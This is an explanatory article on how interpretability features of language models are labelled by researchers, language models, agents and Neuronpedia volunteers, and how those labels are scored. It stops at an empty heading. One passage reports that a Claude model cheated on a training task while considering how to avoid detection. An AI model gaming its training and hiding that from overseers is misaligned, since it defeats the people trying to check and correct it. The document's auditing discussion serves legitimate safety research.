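# Human Volunteers and Language Models as Labelers of Interpretability Features

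## What neurons and features are, and what it means to label one

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a neural network works by examining its internal parts. Much of the work consists of giving those parts short descriptions, called labels, such as "Arabic script" or "academic citations". Researchers wrote the early labels by hand. Language models now write them in bulk, and volunteers and paid workers have written or checked some. It matters who labels well, because there can be millions of parts and a wrong label misleads anyone who relies on it.

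### Neurons and activations

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer contains a block of neurons. A neuron multiplies its inputs by weights learned in training, adds them up, and puts the sum through a simple nonlinear function. The result is the neuron's activation on that token. Some writers use "neuron" more loosely, but *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) reserves it for the values just after the nonlinearity, and most work on labeling follows that usage. The arithmetic is well understood, but according to Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, nobody knows why it results in the behavior people see.

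Researchers usually study what a neuron does by looking at examples. They run a large body of text through the model, record the neuron's activation on every token, and sort the passages by their highest activation. The passages at the top of the list are called the top-activating examples. If they all concern Korean cooking, the researchers might hypothesize that the neuron responds to that topic. This is only a hypothesis, because the top examples leave out the weaker activations, which are usually far more numerous.

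### Why one neuron can have several meanings

The examples that activate a neuron often have nothing in common. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A neuron in an older vision model is active on the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Neurons like these, which are active on several unrelated concepts, are called polysemantic. A neuron with one meaning is called monosemantic.

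The best-known explanation comes from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*. It assumes that a network represents a concept as a direction, meaning a particular pattern of activation across many neurons. A layer of *n* neurons has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. A network can therefore store more concepts than it has neurons, but with some interference, so that when one concept is present, others appear to be slightly present too. If each concept is rare, two of them seldom occur together and the interference does little harm. Elhage and colleagues call this arrangement superposition.

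They showed this by training a tiny network to store five concepts in two dimensions. When the concepts were common, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon. Each neuron is one axis of the space, and with only two axes for five concepts, each neuron ends up representing several. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that this may be an efficient code rather than a failure of training.

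Superposition is not the only cause of polysemantic neurons, as a small calculation by Bricken and colleagues shows. Take a model with a single on-off neuron and four equally common concepts, A to D, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron is active only on A, the model predicts the next token perfectly after A and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron is polysemantic and active on both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.7. Results like this one persuaded Bricken and colleagues to give up trying to build language models whose neurons would each respond to a single concept from the start.

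### How a sparse autoencoder yields features

They turned instead to taking a finished model apart. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that learns to rewrite the activations of the first. It has two steps. An encoder turns the list of activations **x** into a much longer list of numbers *f*₁, *f*₂, *f*₃ and so on, nearly all of them zero. A decoder then tries to rebuild **x** from the few that are not zero:

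**x** ≈ **b** + *f*₁**d**₁ + *f*₂**d**₂ + *f*₃**d**₃ + …

Here **b** is a constant and each **d** is a fixed direction that the SAE has learned. Training penalizes the error in the rebuilt activations and the total size of the *f* values. The second penalty keeps most *f* values at zero. Each unit of the long list, with its direction, is a feature. Bricken and colleagues turned a layer of 512 neurons into 4,096 features this way, using 8 billion samples of the layer's activations.

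One of the 4,096 features is active mainly on Arabic script. A researcher looking only at neurons would have missed it. Bricken and colleagues searched every neuron's top 20 examples for Arabic and found only one Arabic passage.

"Feature" also has an older, looser meaning, roughly "a property of the input that the network represents". Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of this looser sense without committing to any. In work on labeling, a feature is usually one unit of an SAE. Researchers hope that the unit stands for one concept, but they have to check whether it does.

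There is decent evidence that features are easier to interpret than neurons. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, one of the paper's authors scored 162 features and neurons for interpretability without knowing which was which. The median score was 0 for neurons and 12 for features. A score of 0 meant that he could not form any hypothesis, and a score above 8 counted as quite interpretable. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) also found that labels for features scored well above labels for neurons, with a language model as the judge.

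Later work casts doubt on the gap between neurons and SAE features. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) finds that units a model already contains are almost as easy to interpret as SAE features. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) concludes that many features of transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but imitate what a layer computes, are "neurons in disguise". Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) report in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting points score close to fully trained ones on several common tests. A good score therefore does not prove that a feature is a real part of how the model works. For labeling, this means that features, like neurons, can be polysemantic.

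### What a label claims

A label is a claim about when a unit is active. Under the strict reading in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, a label means that the unit is active on all inputs that refer to the concept, and only on those. "All" and "only" are separate claims, and each has its own measure.

- **Precision** is the share of inputs fitting the label that activate the feature.
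- **Recall** is the share of inputs activating the feature that fit the label.

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, gives the example of a feature that is active on the word "stop" when it follows "don't" or "won't". A hypothetical body of text contains "stop" 1,000 times, 60 of them after "don't" and 40 after "won't".

| Label | Inputs that fit the label | Of those, inputs that activate the feature | Precision | Recall |
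|---|---|---|---|---|
| the word "stop" | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 100% |
| "stop" after "don't" | 60 | 60 | 100% | 60% |
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 100 | 100 | 100% | 100% |

The label "the word *stop*" is too broad. It covers every case in which the feature is active, but also 900 in which it is inactive, which lowers its precision. The label "*stop* after *don't*" is too narrow. The feature is active in every case this label covers, but the label misses the 40 active cases with "won't", which lowers its recall.

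Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, credit their coauthor Leo Gao with discovering a "don't stop" neuron and with being the first to notice that labels were too broad. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, add that the label "stop" still earned a high automated score, and that the problem gets worse as features become more specific.

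Low precision is easy to overlook. A labeler can check recall using the passages already on the screen, where the feature is active, but checking precision requires searching for passages that fit the label and don't activate the feature. Random text is little help. Paulo and colleagues put the share of contexts that activate a typical SAE feature below 0.01%, and if the label is about the word "stop", a random passage from the remainder probably won't contain it.

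Low recall, by contrast, comes from labeling a feature only from the examples that activate it most. Paulo and colleagues found that such labels were concise and specific but failed to cover the weaker activations. For example, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) named a feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet after the Golden Gate Bridge. Its strongest activations are nearly all on references to the bridge, but its weaker ones include other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a blog post, objects that the feature is usually active on text unrelated to the bridge, and that the name gives a false sense of security.

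How bad that is depends on how weak an activation can be and still count. For the Arabic feature, Bricken and colleagues found that 81% of the tokens on which it was active were in Arabic script, so the label "Arabic script" had a recall of 81%. Recall was 25% where the feature was barely active and 98% where it was strongly active. The label's precision was also below 100%, because the feature was not active on the common prefix "al-", where a second Arabic feature was active instead.

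Some features fit this scheme badly. Paulo and colleagues describe one that makes the model produce words related to reputation but has no simple description in terms of the text the model has just processed. A label for it would have to describe its effect on the model's output, which precision and recall as defined here do not measure.

### What labels are for, and why researchers could not write them all

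Labels let people search the inside of a model in ordinary language. For this purpose, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, released a description of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. People also use labels to choose which unit to adjust when they want to steer a model. Bricken and colleagues held single features at high values while their small model generated text, and the text matched the features' labels.

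Safety researchers are drawn to features as a way to audit models. OpenAI hopes to interpret its largest models in order to detect safety problems before and after deployment. Templeton and colleagues found features connected with deception, backdoors in code and biological weapons, but warned against reading too much into them, since a model can represent lying without lying. Errors in labels can directly mislead an auditor. If an auditor watches a feature labeled "deception" and the label has low recall, much of what activates the feature is something else, and the auditor gets false alarms. If the label has low precision, the feature stays inactive through much real deception, and the auditor misses it.

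For years researchers did this work by reading examples one unit at a time, which takes too long for a whole model. GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019, is tiny by current standards but has 307,200 neurons. At five minutes each, one person working full time would need almost 13 years. SAEs can have far more features than that. Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4, and the largest of the three that Templeton and colleagues trained has about 34 million. Roughly 65% of those were never active in a sample of ten million tokens, but the other 12 million would still take the same person about 500 years. Each new model also needs new features. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) describes Google's Gemma Scope 2 as supplying SAEs and transcoders for every model in the Gemma 3 family, from 270 million parameters to 27 billion.

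Researchers still label features by hand on a small scale. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) does so, though each of its transcoders has 163,840 features.

### Who the human labelers are

Papers in this field often compare a language model with "humans", and the word covers very different people.

Volunteers are unpaid and usually have no training in interpretability. The main example is the early players of Neuronpedia, a website that began as a game about explaining neurons and has since become a research tool for SAEs. Crowd workers do small tasks for small payments on platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, asked crowd workers whether images showed a given concept. About 13% of the answers were wrong, even though the concepts were as simple as "lizard". Contractors are also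 paid, but they work for one client under its instructions. Bills and colleagues used contractors both to write labels and to grade them.

Researchers label features as part of their own studies, and they know what an SAE is and how its features tend to behave. Domain experts know the subject a feature concerns, as a geneticist would for a feature active on DNA sequences. Finding the right label can depend on such knowledge. Bricken and colleagues found three features that were active on base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. One was more active on letters and another on digits. The third made no sense until somebody noticed that it was especially active on "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. It responded to base64 that encodes ordinary text, which a labeler who could not decode base64 would have been unlikely to discover.

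A result about one of these groups may not hold for another. OpenAI's statement that GPT-4 gave worse explanations than humans is based on work by contractors. EleutherAI's finding that models and humans write similar explanations is based on 35 features labeled by one researcher. Choi and colleagues compare their descriptions with those of "a human expert", and none of these three comparisons included a volunteer.

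### Three views of who should do the work

OpenAI argues that language models should write the labels because there are too many units for people to label. It also expects the explanations to improve as the models do.

The argument for using volunteers is that they notice patterns the models miss. A person reading the examples may see that a neuron responds to an exact phrase when a model's label gives only a vague topic, or that the neuron has two unrelated meanings.

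The remaining view is that people are more useful for checking labels than for writing them. Deciding whether a passage or an image fits a label is a small task that needs little training, and researchers can combine several people's answers to reduce errors.

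## The case for letting language models write the labels

OpenAI made this case in May 2023, when it released GPT-4's labels for every neuron in GPT-2 XL. Its first reason was the sheer number of neurons in a large model. Its larger aim was to automate alignment research, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. OpenAI expected automated research to keep pace with AI, with later models finding better explanations than GPT-4 had.

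OpenAI called GPT-4's labels imperfect and reported that most of them scored poorly. But because every label had a score, researchers could see where the method failed and use machine learning to improve it. Much of the later work has followed this plan.

### How GPT-4 labeled the neurons of GPT-2

In the method of Bills and colleagues, an explainer model writes labels for the neurons of a subject model, and a simulator model tests the labels. They used GPT-2 XL as the subject and GPT-4 as both explainer and simulator.

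The researchers collected each neuron's 20 top-activating examples from tens of thousands of text excerpts. GPT-4 received these examples as a list of tokens, each followed by its activation on a scale from 0 to 10, and wrote a short label. *Automated Interpretability*, a set of class notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), reports that GPT-4 wrote better labels from top-activating examples than from random ones.

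Next, GPT-4 acted as the simulator. It received the label and some text, without the activations, and had to predict the activation on each token. According to Choi and colleagues, the researchers averaged the numbers from 0 to 10, weighting each by the probability GPT-4 gave it, instead of taking the likeliest answer. If GPT-4 gave 70% to 8 and 30% to 10, the simulated activation was 8.6.

Finally, the researchers compared the simulated activations with the true ones. The simulation score is the Pearson correlation between the two. For true activations *a*₁, *a*₂, … with mean *ā*, and simulated activations *s*₁, *s*₂, … with mean *s̄*, it is

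*r* = Σ(*aᵢ* − *ā*)(*sᵢ* − *s̄*) / √[Σ(*aᵢ* − *ā*)² × Σ(*sᵢ* − *s̄*)²]

Here is the calculation for a passage of five tokens.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Token 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activation | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Simulated activation | 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| True, minus its mean | −2 | −2 | 6 | −2 | 0 | |
| Simulated, minus its mean | −3 | −3 | 7 | 2 | −3 | |
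| Product of the two differences | 6 | 6 | 42 | −4 | 0 | |

The products add up to 50. The squared differences add up to 48 for the true activations and 80 for the simulated ones, so *r* = 50 / √(48 × 80), or about 0.81. The simulator correctly predicted the peak on the third token, but it wrongly predicted activity on the fourth and missed the weak activation on the fifth. If it had predicted 0 on the fourth token, the score would have been 0.97. Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so a simulator that predicted half of every true activation would score 1.

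The choice of text strongly affects the score. Most neurons are seldom active, so a small random sample may contain few activations or none, and if there are none the formula divides by zero. Polysemantic neurons are also a problem, because no simple label may fit their whole range of activity. Bills and colleagues therefore also scored labels on a mixture of top-activating and random excerpts. The top excerpts guarantee some activity to predict, while the random ones lower the scores of labels so broad that the simulator predicts activity everywhere. A high score on this mixture mainly means that the label fits the neuron's strongest activations.

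Bills and colleagues also used a more demanding test, in which they replaced a neuron's activations with the simulated ones while GPT-2 XL was running and measured how much the model's predictions changed. A label scores 1 if the predictions stay the same, and 0 if the simulated activations do no better than the neuron's average activation would. The test takes a lot of compute, so they mostly relied on correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

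### What GPT-4's labels scored

More than 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, or about one in 300, had a label that scored at least 0.8. OpenAI found most of these high-scoring neurons uninteresting. The vast majority of labels scored poorly, and Choi and colleagues give the average score as 0.151. An outside audit, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, found discouraging results even for the highest-scoring labels.

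The results only partly support the idea that labels will improve as AI does. Larger explainers wrote better labels, but Atkinson and Feucht describe the gains as slow. Scores also fell sharply as the subject model grew, possibly because later layers are harder to explain. Stronger explainers will therefore help only if they improve faster than subject models become harder to label.

One way OpenAI raised the scores was to have GPT-4 look for counterexamples to its own labels. Suppose its first label for the "don't stop" neuron is "the word *stop*". GPT-4 proposes sentences that might prove this wrong, such as "The bus will stop here". The researchers run them through GPT-2 XL and find the neuron inactive, and GPT-4 uses that result to narrow the label. This method is well suited to labels that are too broad.

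Bills and colleagues also tried labeling directions in a layer instead of single neurons. They started with a random direction and had GPT-4 label it and simulate its activations. They then adjusted the direction to bring its true activations closer to the simulated ones, and repeated the process. In the layer they tested, the resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, against 0.147 for the layer's neurons. This suggests that many of the poor scores were due to the neurons rather than to GPT-4's skill at labeling. The result also fits the later finding that labels for SAE features score better than labels for neurons.

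### EleutherAI's pipeline for SAE features

Paulo and colleagues adapted the method to SAE features and openly available models. They ran 10 million tokens of web text through the subject model in 256-token passages and recorded which features were active. Even with this much text, an average of 15% of the features were never active in an SAE with 131,000 features per layer, trained on Google's Gemma 2 9B.

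The explainer, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, receives 40 examples of 32 tokens each for every feature. Double angle brackets mark the active tokens, and a list after each example gives their strengths. The model's instructions are to describe briefly what the examples have in common, without listing several possible interpretations. Because the examples are short, Paulo and colleagues expect the pipeline to do badly on features that depend on longer stretches of text.

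They tried three ways of choosing the 40 examples. The first takes the examples with the highest activations, as OpenAI did. The second draws at random from all the examples on which the feature is active. The third sorts those examples by strength into ten equal groups and takes some from each.

A second model, the scorer, then tests the label. Because an SAE feature is inactive almost all the time, Paulo and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a label lets the scorer tell active cases from inactive ones. They cared less about predicting exact activation strengths, as in simulation, which also takes far more compute. They used two main tests.

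In **detection**, the scorer reads the label and five unmarked passages. For each passage, it answers 1 if it predicts that the feature is active anywhere in the passage and 0 if not.

In **fuzzing**, the scorer sees passages with some words marked and judges whether the marks fit the label. If the label is about positions in American football, the scorer should accept marks around "tight end" and reject marks around "about". EleutherAI made the incorrect examples by marking randomly chosen inactive tokens in passages where the feature was active.

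Each score is the share of correct answers. In their main comparisons, Paulo and colleagues used 100 passages on which the feature was active, ten from each level of strength, and 100 on which it was inactive. Guessing would score about 0.5, and random labels had a median score of 0.51 on both tests. The pipeline's labels had median scores of about 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection. These are well above chance, but a typical label still led the scorer to answer wrongly about a quarter of the time.

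In these tests, the choice of examples could determine whether a label was good or bad. Examples from the whole range gave better labels on average, but not for every feature, as two cases from Paulo and colleagues show.

| Feature | Examples given to the explainer | Label, in brief | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Buffer" | Strongest only | A buffer that separates or protects things | 0.80 | 0.74 |
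| "Buffer" | Whole range | Buffers and zones, but also "buff" and the television character Buffy | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Food | Strongest only | Food and eating, often leftovers | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Food | Whole range | Words near prepositions and articles | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The strongest examples of the "buffer" feature didn't show that it responds to a string of letters as well as to a concept. The food feature had a clear pattern, but the weaker examples added so much noise that the explainer described the feature in terms of grammar instead.

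### When fuzzing and detection disagree

A label can score well on fuzzing but poorly on detection. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature in layer 8 of Gemma 2 9B that is active mostly on the word "is", in sentences such as "For instance, this is technically correct syntax". The explainer labeled it "Verbs that link a subject to additional information" and added that the tone is often formal or descriptive. This label scored 0.9 on fuzzing but only 0.43 on detection, which is worse than guessing.

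In fuzzing, the scorer correctly accepts the marked word "is" as a linking verb. In detection, the passages have no marks, and the label is too vague to show which of the many English passages with linking verbs it covers. The scorer rejected passages on which the feature was active and accepted others on which it was inactive, including one about a neuroscientist's research. A high fuzzing score with a low detection score therefore suggests that a label identifies the right kind of word but not the right context.

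Simulation and fuzzing can also give the same label very different scores. One feature's label describes web addresses that contain query parameters, the part of an address that requests specific data. It scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation. In fuzzing, the scorer only had to tell marked links from marked words that were not links. In simulation, it had to predict which pieces of a link would activate the feature, and the label did not indicate which ones.

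All of these tests concern the text a feature responds to. Paulo and colleagues added intervention scoring for features better described by their effect on the output. They strengthen the feature while the subject model writes, then check whether the scorer assigns the label a higher probability given the resulting text than given ordinary output. Features with low fuzzing scores did slightly better on this test, so some features that look impossible to label may only need a different kind of label.

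The results on model strength were again mixed. Larger explainers wrote higher-scoring labels, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's labels scored little better than Llama 3.1 70B's. Paulo and colleagues note that they had not adapted their prompts to Claude. Asking the explainer to reason step by step barely changed the scores. In EleutherAI's earlier experiments, extra information led models to overthink and write vaguer labels.

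### Training a model to write labels

OpenAI and EleutherAI prompted general-purpose models to write labels. Choi and colleagues, at the research group Transluce, instead trained a model specifically for labeling, following OpenAI's suggestion that a score can be used to improve labels as well as measure their quality.

They began by having a small model, GPT-4o-mini, write many labels for the same neuron and keeping the one with the highest simulation score. To get varied labels, they changed the prompt each time, showing 10 to 20 top-activating examples and a different solved puzzle. One neuron in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct shows why this helps. Its top examples included a notice to shareholders in capital letters, a Russian passage about data sets, and an Italian one about black holes. Four of five labels scored 0.28 or less, including one about official documentation and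 one about capital letters. The fifth, which described word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", scored 0.86.

Scoring so many labels with a large simulator would have been too slow, so Choi and colleagues trained a small one. A simulator learns best from good labels, but they needed a simulator to find out which labels were good. So they first trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict activations from randomly chosen labels. They then used that rough simulator to pick the best label for each of 2,000 other neurons, and trained a second simulator on those labels.

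With the improved simulator, they trained the explainer as follows.

1. GPT-4o-mini wrote 50 labels for each of 2,000 neurons.
2. The simulator picked the best label for each neuron's positive activations and the best for its negative ones, since neurons in this model can go below zero.
3. GPT-4o-mini trained on the winners, learning to write such a label directly from the examples.
4. The trained GPT-4o-mini wrote 25 labels for every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, all 458,752 of them, and the simulator again picked the best.
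5. A copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained on the winning labels for 8,000 of those neurons.

Training a model to reproduce another model's best output is called distillation. Without it, GPT-4o-mini would have needed about 150 attempts per neuron to match what the distilled version achieved in 50. The distilled Llama model scored higher still, although it is far smaller than GPT-4 and no larger than the model it was labeling. The labels also scored slightly higher than a human expert's in these tests.

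The typical score in most layers was close to 0.5 or higher, whereas OpenAI's were mostly near 0. The subject models, texts and simulators all differed, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training. Choi and colleagues also used mostly top-activating examples to write and score the labels, so a high score is weak evidence of how well a label fits a neuron's weaker activations. They warn that a trained simulator might come to favor labels that people find harder to understand.

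### Agents that run their own experiments

An explainer that only reads examples cannot test how a feature responds to text or images outside those examples. OpenAI's long-term goal was for models to "form, test, and iterate on fully general hypotheses" as a researcher does. That requires an agent, a language model that can use tools and choose its next step based on the results.

An early one was MAIA, the Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent, which a team led by Tamar Rott Shaham and Sarah Schwettmann built in 2024 for models that process images. As Atkinson and Feucht explain, MAIA gives GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can read images, tools to look up the images that most activate a neuron, generate new images from a description, edit existing ones, and keep a log of its experiments. If a neuron's top images all show dogs on grass, for example, GPT-4V can generate a dog indoors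 and an empty lawn to see which one activates the neuron.

The team also tested the labels experimentally. One copy of GPT-4 turned the competing labels into descriptions of images. Another chose, for each label, the seven images that should activate the neuron most and the seven that should activate it least. The team then measured the neuron's actual activations on both groups. A larger difference between the groups meant a better label.

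Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, applied the same idea to text. Their agent keeps several rival labels for a feature. For each label, it writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar prompts that should not, and runs them through the subject model. It ranks the labels on seven measures, including versions of detection and fuzzing, then finds where the best ones are weakest and revises them. The first label for one feature described expressions of knowledge in technology and troubleshooting. The agent's revisions added that the text was in informal French.

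Marin-Llobet and Ferrando compared each feature's revised labels with its original label. A revised label came first for 64% of features with GPT-4o-mini as the agent, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But the agent could revise a label up to four times, so as many as four revised labels competed with one original. If all five were equally good, a revised one would still come first 80% of the time. The French example is better evidence that experiments help, because it shows a specific mistake and its correction.

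If labels with different meanings score about equally well, the agent can also report them all and flag the feature as polysemantic. *NeuronScope* (2026) describes a multi-agent system built on the assumption that a neuron may need more than one label. The system breaks a neuron's activations into small units of meaning, groups these into separate senses, and refines a label for each sense using the neuron's activations. These labels matched the true activations significantly better than labels written in one pass.

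A more recent agent, from *From Input to Output* (2026), investigates both what activates a feature and how the feature affects the output. It can change the wording around a word to find out what the feature depends on, or alter the feature's activation and observe what the model writes. It then revises its explanation of how the feature's triggers and effects are connected. When a revision succeeds, the agent saves the approach as a reusable skill for later features, including those of other models. OpenAI had acknowledged that its own method was limited because it ignored downstream effects. It pointed out that a neuron active on periods might be signaling that the next word needs a capital letter, or might be counting sentences.

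### Models that describe activations directly

Every method so far infers a unit's meaning from examples of when it is active. Another approach is to feed the activations themselves into a language model and have it describe them. Paulo and colleagues mention the simplest version as a possibly cheaper alternative. A researcher asks the subject model what a placeholder word means and inserts the feature at that word's position. The model then continues the text as though the feature were the word's meaning.

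Later researchers trained models for the task. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trains explainers to answer questions such as which inputs activate a given direction in a given layer. If the direction is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good answer is "city names". *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) describes a related kind of model, the activation oracle, which learns from questions whose answers are known from the text that produced the activations.

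Such training needs correct answers to learn from. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that doesn't need them. A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models. The verbalizer turns the activations at one point in a text into a written description, and the reconstructor tries to recover the activations from that description alone. Training rewards the pair according to the share of the variation in the original activations that the reconstructor recovers. The design resembles a sparse autoencoder, with ordinary language in place of the list of features.

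Anthropic has used the method on its own models. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders*, when Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, the descriptions indicated that it was considering how to avoid detection. The method also helped researchers find the training data that had caused an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 to answer some English questions in other languages.

A description can be useful to the reconstructor and still be partly false. *From Correlation to Cause* notes that these models make false claims about the text the subject model has read, and that further training does not make this less frequent. Those claims can be checked when the text is available, but a feature label is harder to check because it has to hold across many texts.

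Natural language autoencoders describe activations at a single point in a text, so they were not designed to label features. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, a post on Neuronpedia's blog, Lin and Chanin (2026) tried using one to label SAE features by giving the verbalizer a feature's direction. For some features, this produced a reasonable label that agreed with the top-activating examples. They don't know why this works or why it sometimes fails, and they call the experiment "super unscientific".

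### The models behind Neuronpedia's labels

Neuronpedia is an example of machine labeling in everyday use. According to *Announcing Neuronpedia*, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote its early SAE labels. OpenAI's 2023 labeling method has stayed in use longer than the models that first ran it. Neuronpedia's page on its version of the method, *oai_token-act-pair*, lists labels by GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1.

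Changing the model did not fix every label, because some prompts left out information that any explainer would have needed. Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, gives the example of a feature that is active just before the number 8. The old prompt drew attention to the token where the feature was most active, and even Claude 3.7 Sonnet labeled it "citation numbers". Lin's new prompt also listed the tokens that came next, and the label became "say 8". The new prompt also includes the words that the feature makes most likely as output. Those words were enough to relabel another feature as "cities", where the old method had found a mixture of places, political words and code.

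As models improved, Neuronpedia needed to give them fewer instructions. Its page on a newer prompt, *np_acts-logits-general*, describes the method as relying more on the model's intelligence than on instructions and examples. Neuronpedia's *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b* reports that in November 2025 the site replaced many older labels for Google's Gemma 2 models, using a general explainer designed for models that reason before answering. Many current labels come from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model. A Neuronpedia feature page from 2026 lets visitors request a label from Claude Haiku 4.5 or from a natural language autoencoder.

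The quality of the labels varies. Neuronpedia's *np_token-act-pair-logits* lists labels that Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote with a 2025 prompt, including "Legal citations" and "Mathematical notation", but also "seemingly random tokens in running text" and "unclear". One feature in Gemma 2 9B has three machine-written labels on Neuronpedia. GPT-4o-mini described it as references to different models or types within a system, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as "models and methods". GPT-5-mini, using the same 2023 method as GPT-4o-mini, labeled it as occurrences of the word "model", including its plural and capitalized forms. That label is much easier to test because a researcher can search for the word and see whether the feature is active.

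## The case for volunteers: the Neuronpedia game

Before machine-written labels filled Neuronpedia, the site was a game in which volunteers competed with GPT-4. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, built it in the summer of 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 XL. In *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, Lin (2025) describes the first version as a reference site for the neurons of GPT-2 Small, a smaller model from the same family. He used OpenAI's data and code, and data from Neuroscope, researcher Neel Nanda's site showing the passages that most activate each neuron.

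At first, visitors browsed random neurons. Lin then added a game, hoping to collect good human labels and train a model on them. On the project's funding page, Manifund's *Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders*, a commenter asked why the network couldn't generate the explanations itself. Lin replied that GPT-4 had already written some but that they weren't great, which was why he was asking people for help.

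### How the game worked

The first version was a word-association puzzle. The player saw one neuron from layer 6 of GPT-2 Small, with its top-activating examples as clues and any existing labels below them. The player could vote for a label, write a new one, or skip the neuron. When a player wrote a label, the game gave it a simulation score using OpenAI's method and showed whether it scored higher than the best label so far.

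Skipping a neuron earned a point, just as voting did. One player complained that this made the points meaningless, but Lin didn't want to reward people for voting for a label they thought was bad.

An advanced mode showed each label's author and score. It also let players type in their own text and see how the neuron responded, so they could guess, test and revise, much as later automated agents do.

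Lin imagined millions of people solving neurons every day as they solve crosswords, and AI companies posting each new model as a "campaign". By the time of the full public release, the puzzle had become a role-playing game with pixel art, leaderboards and an item shop, and it covered some SAE features as well as neurons. In a second activity, Dig Mode, players checked whether existing labels were accurate. They earned "bones" for checking, which they could spend on hats for their characters. Lin wanted to use these checks to score labels, but he had not yet connected the two parts of the game.

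### What volunteers noticed

The best argument for volunteers is that some of them described neurons more precisely than GPT-4 did. One early player advised the others that many neurons responded to particular keywords and turns of phrase, not to the vague feelings and topics in the machine-written labels. The player guessed that many were in effect regular expressions, the patterns programmers use to search for exact strings of text.

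Labels still on Neuronpedia show the same contrast. For neuron 1000 in layer 6, a user's label describes text from reviews of science fiction and fantasy, and singles out the word "favorite" as a sign of a review. GPT-4 Turbo's label for the same neuron is "words and phrases related to ratings, evaluations, and comparisons". Neuron 2478 has two labels from users, "Games and recreational activities" and a list that includes basketball, poker, chess and the programming language C++. GPT-4 Turbo described that neuron in terms of numbers, punctuation and academic contexts.

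These cases don't prove that the users were right. Neither page gives a score for any label, and a detailed label can be wrong in more ways than a vague one. The list for neuron 2478 may only repeat what its author saw in the examples. GPT-4 Turbo came out months after the game began, so its labels may not be the ones that players were trying to beat.

Players' comments on Neuronpedia give a better idea of how they worked. One pointed out that a unit supposedly about measurements was most active on words such as "long", "high" and "metres", not the numbers beside them. Another objected that "historical" was too broad for a unit active on Greek and Persian figures. A third tested an idea about titles by typing in a sentence about characters from the video game Diablo. The unit was active on "the" in "Itherael the Archangel of Fate" and, very weakly, in "Deckard Cain the Elder".

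Some players also considered what a unit made the model write next. One described a unit as active when a tech company's name would fit as the next word. The prompts for Neuronpedia's machine labels did not include likely next words until 2025.

The players also failed to explain many neurons. GPT-4 had labeled one neuron as being about expressing personal emotions. A player rejected that label but found it "really hard" to come up with a better one. Another player then suggested that the neuron might respond to words after articles and possessives. In other comments, players more or less gave up.

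Lin designed the game to need no technical knowledge, which would have opened the work to far more people than there are interpretability researchers. But the beta test was a poor test of whether people without that knowledge could do the work. According to Manifund, Lin had at first announced the game only on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who work on AI safety. Players also had to log in through GitHub, a site for programmers, and some who left feedback were interpretability researchers. Lin later added other ways to log in, but he did not report how well players without a technical background did.

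### What "half beat GPT-4" means

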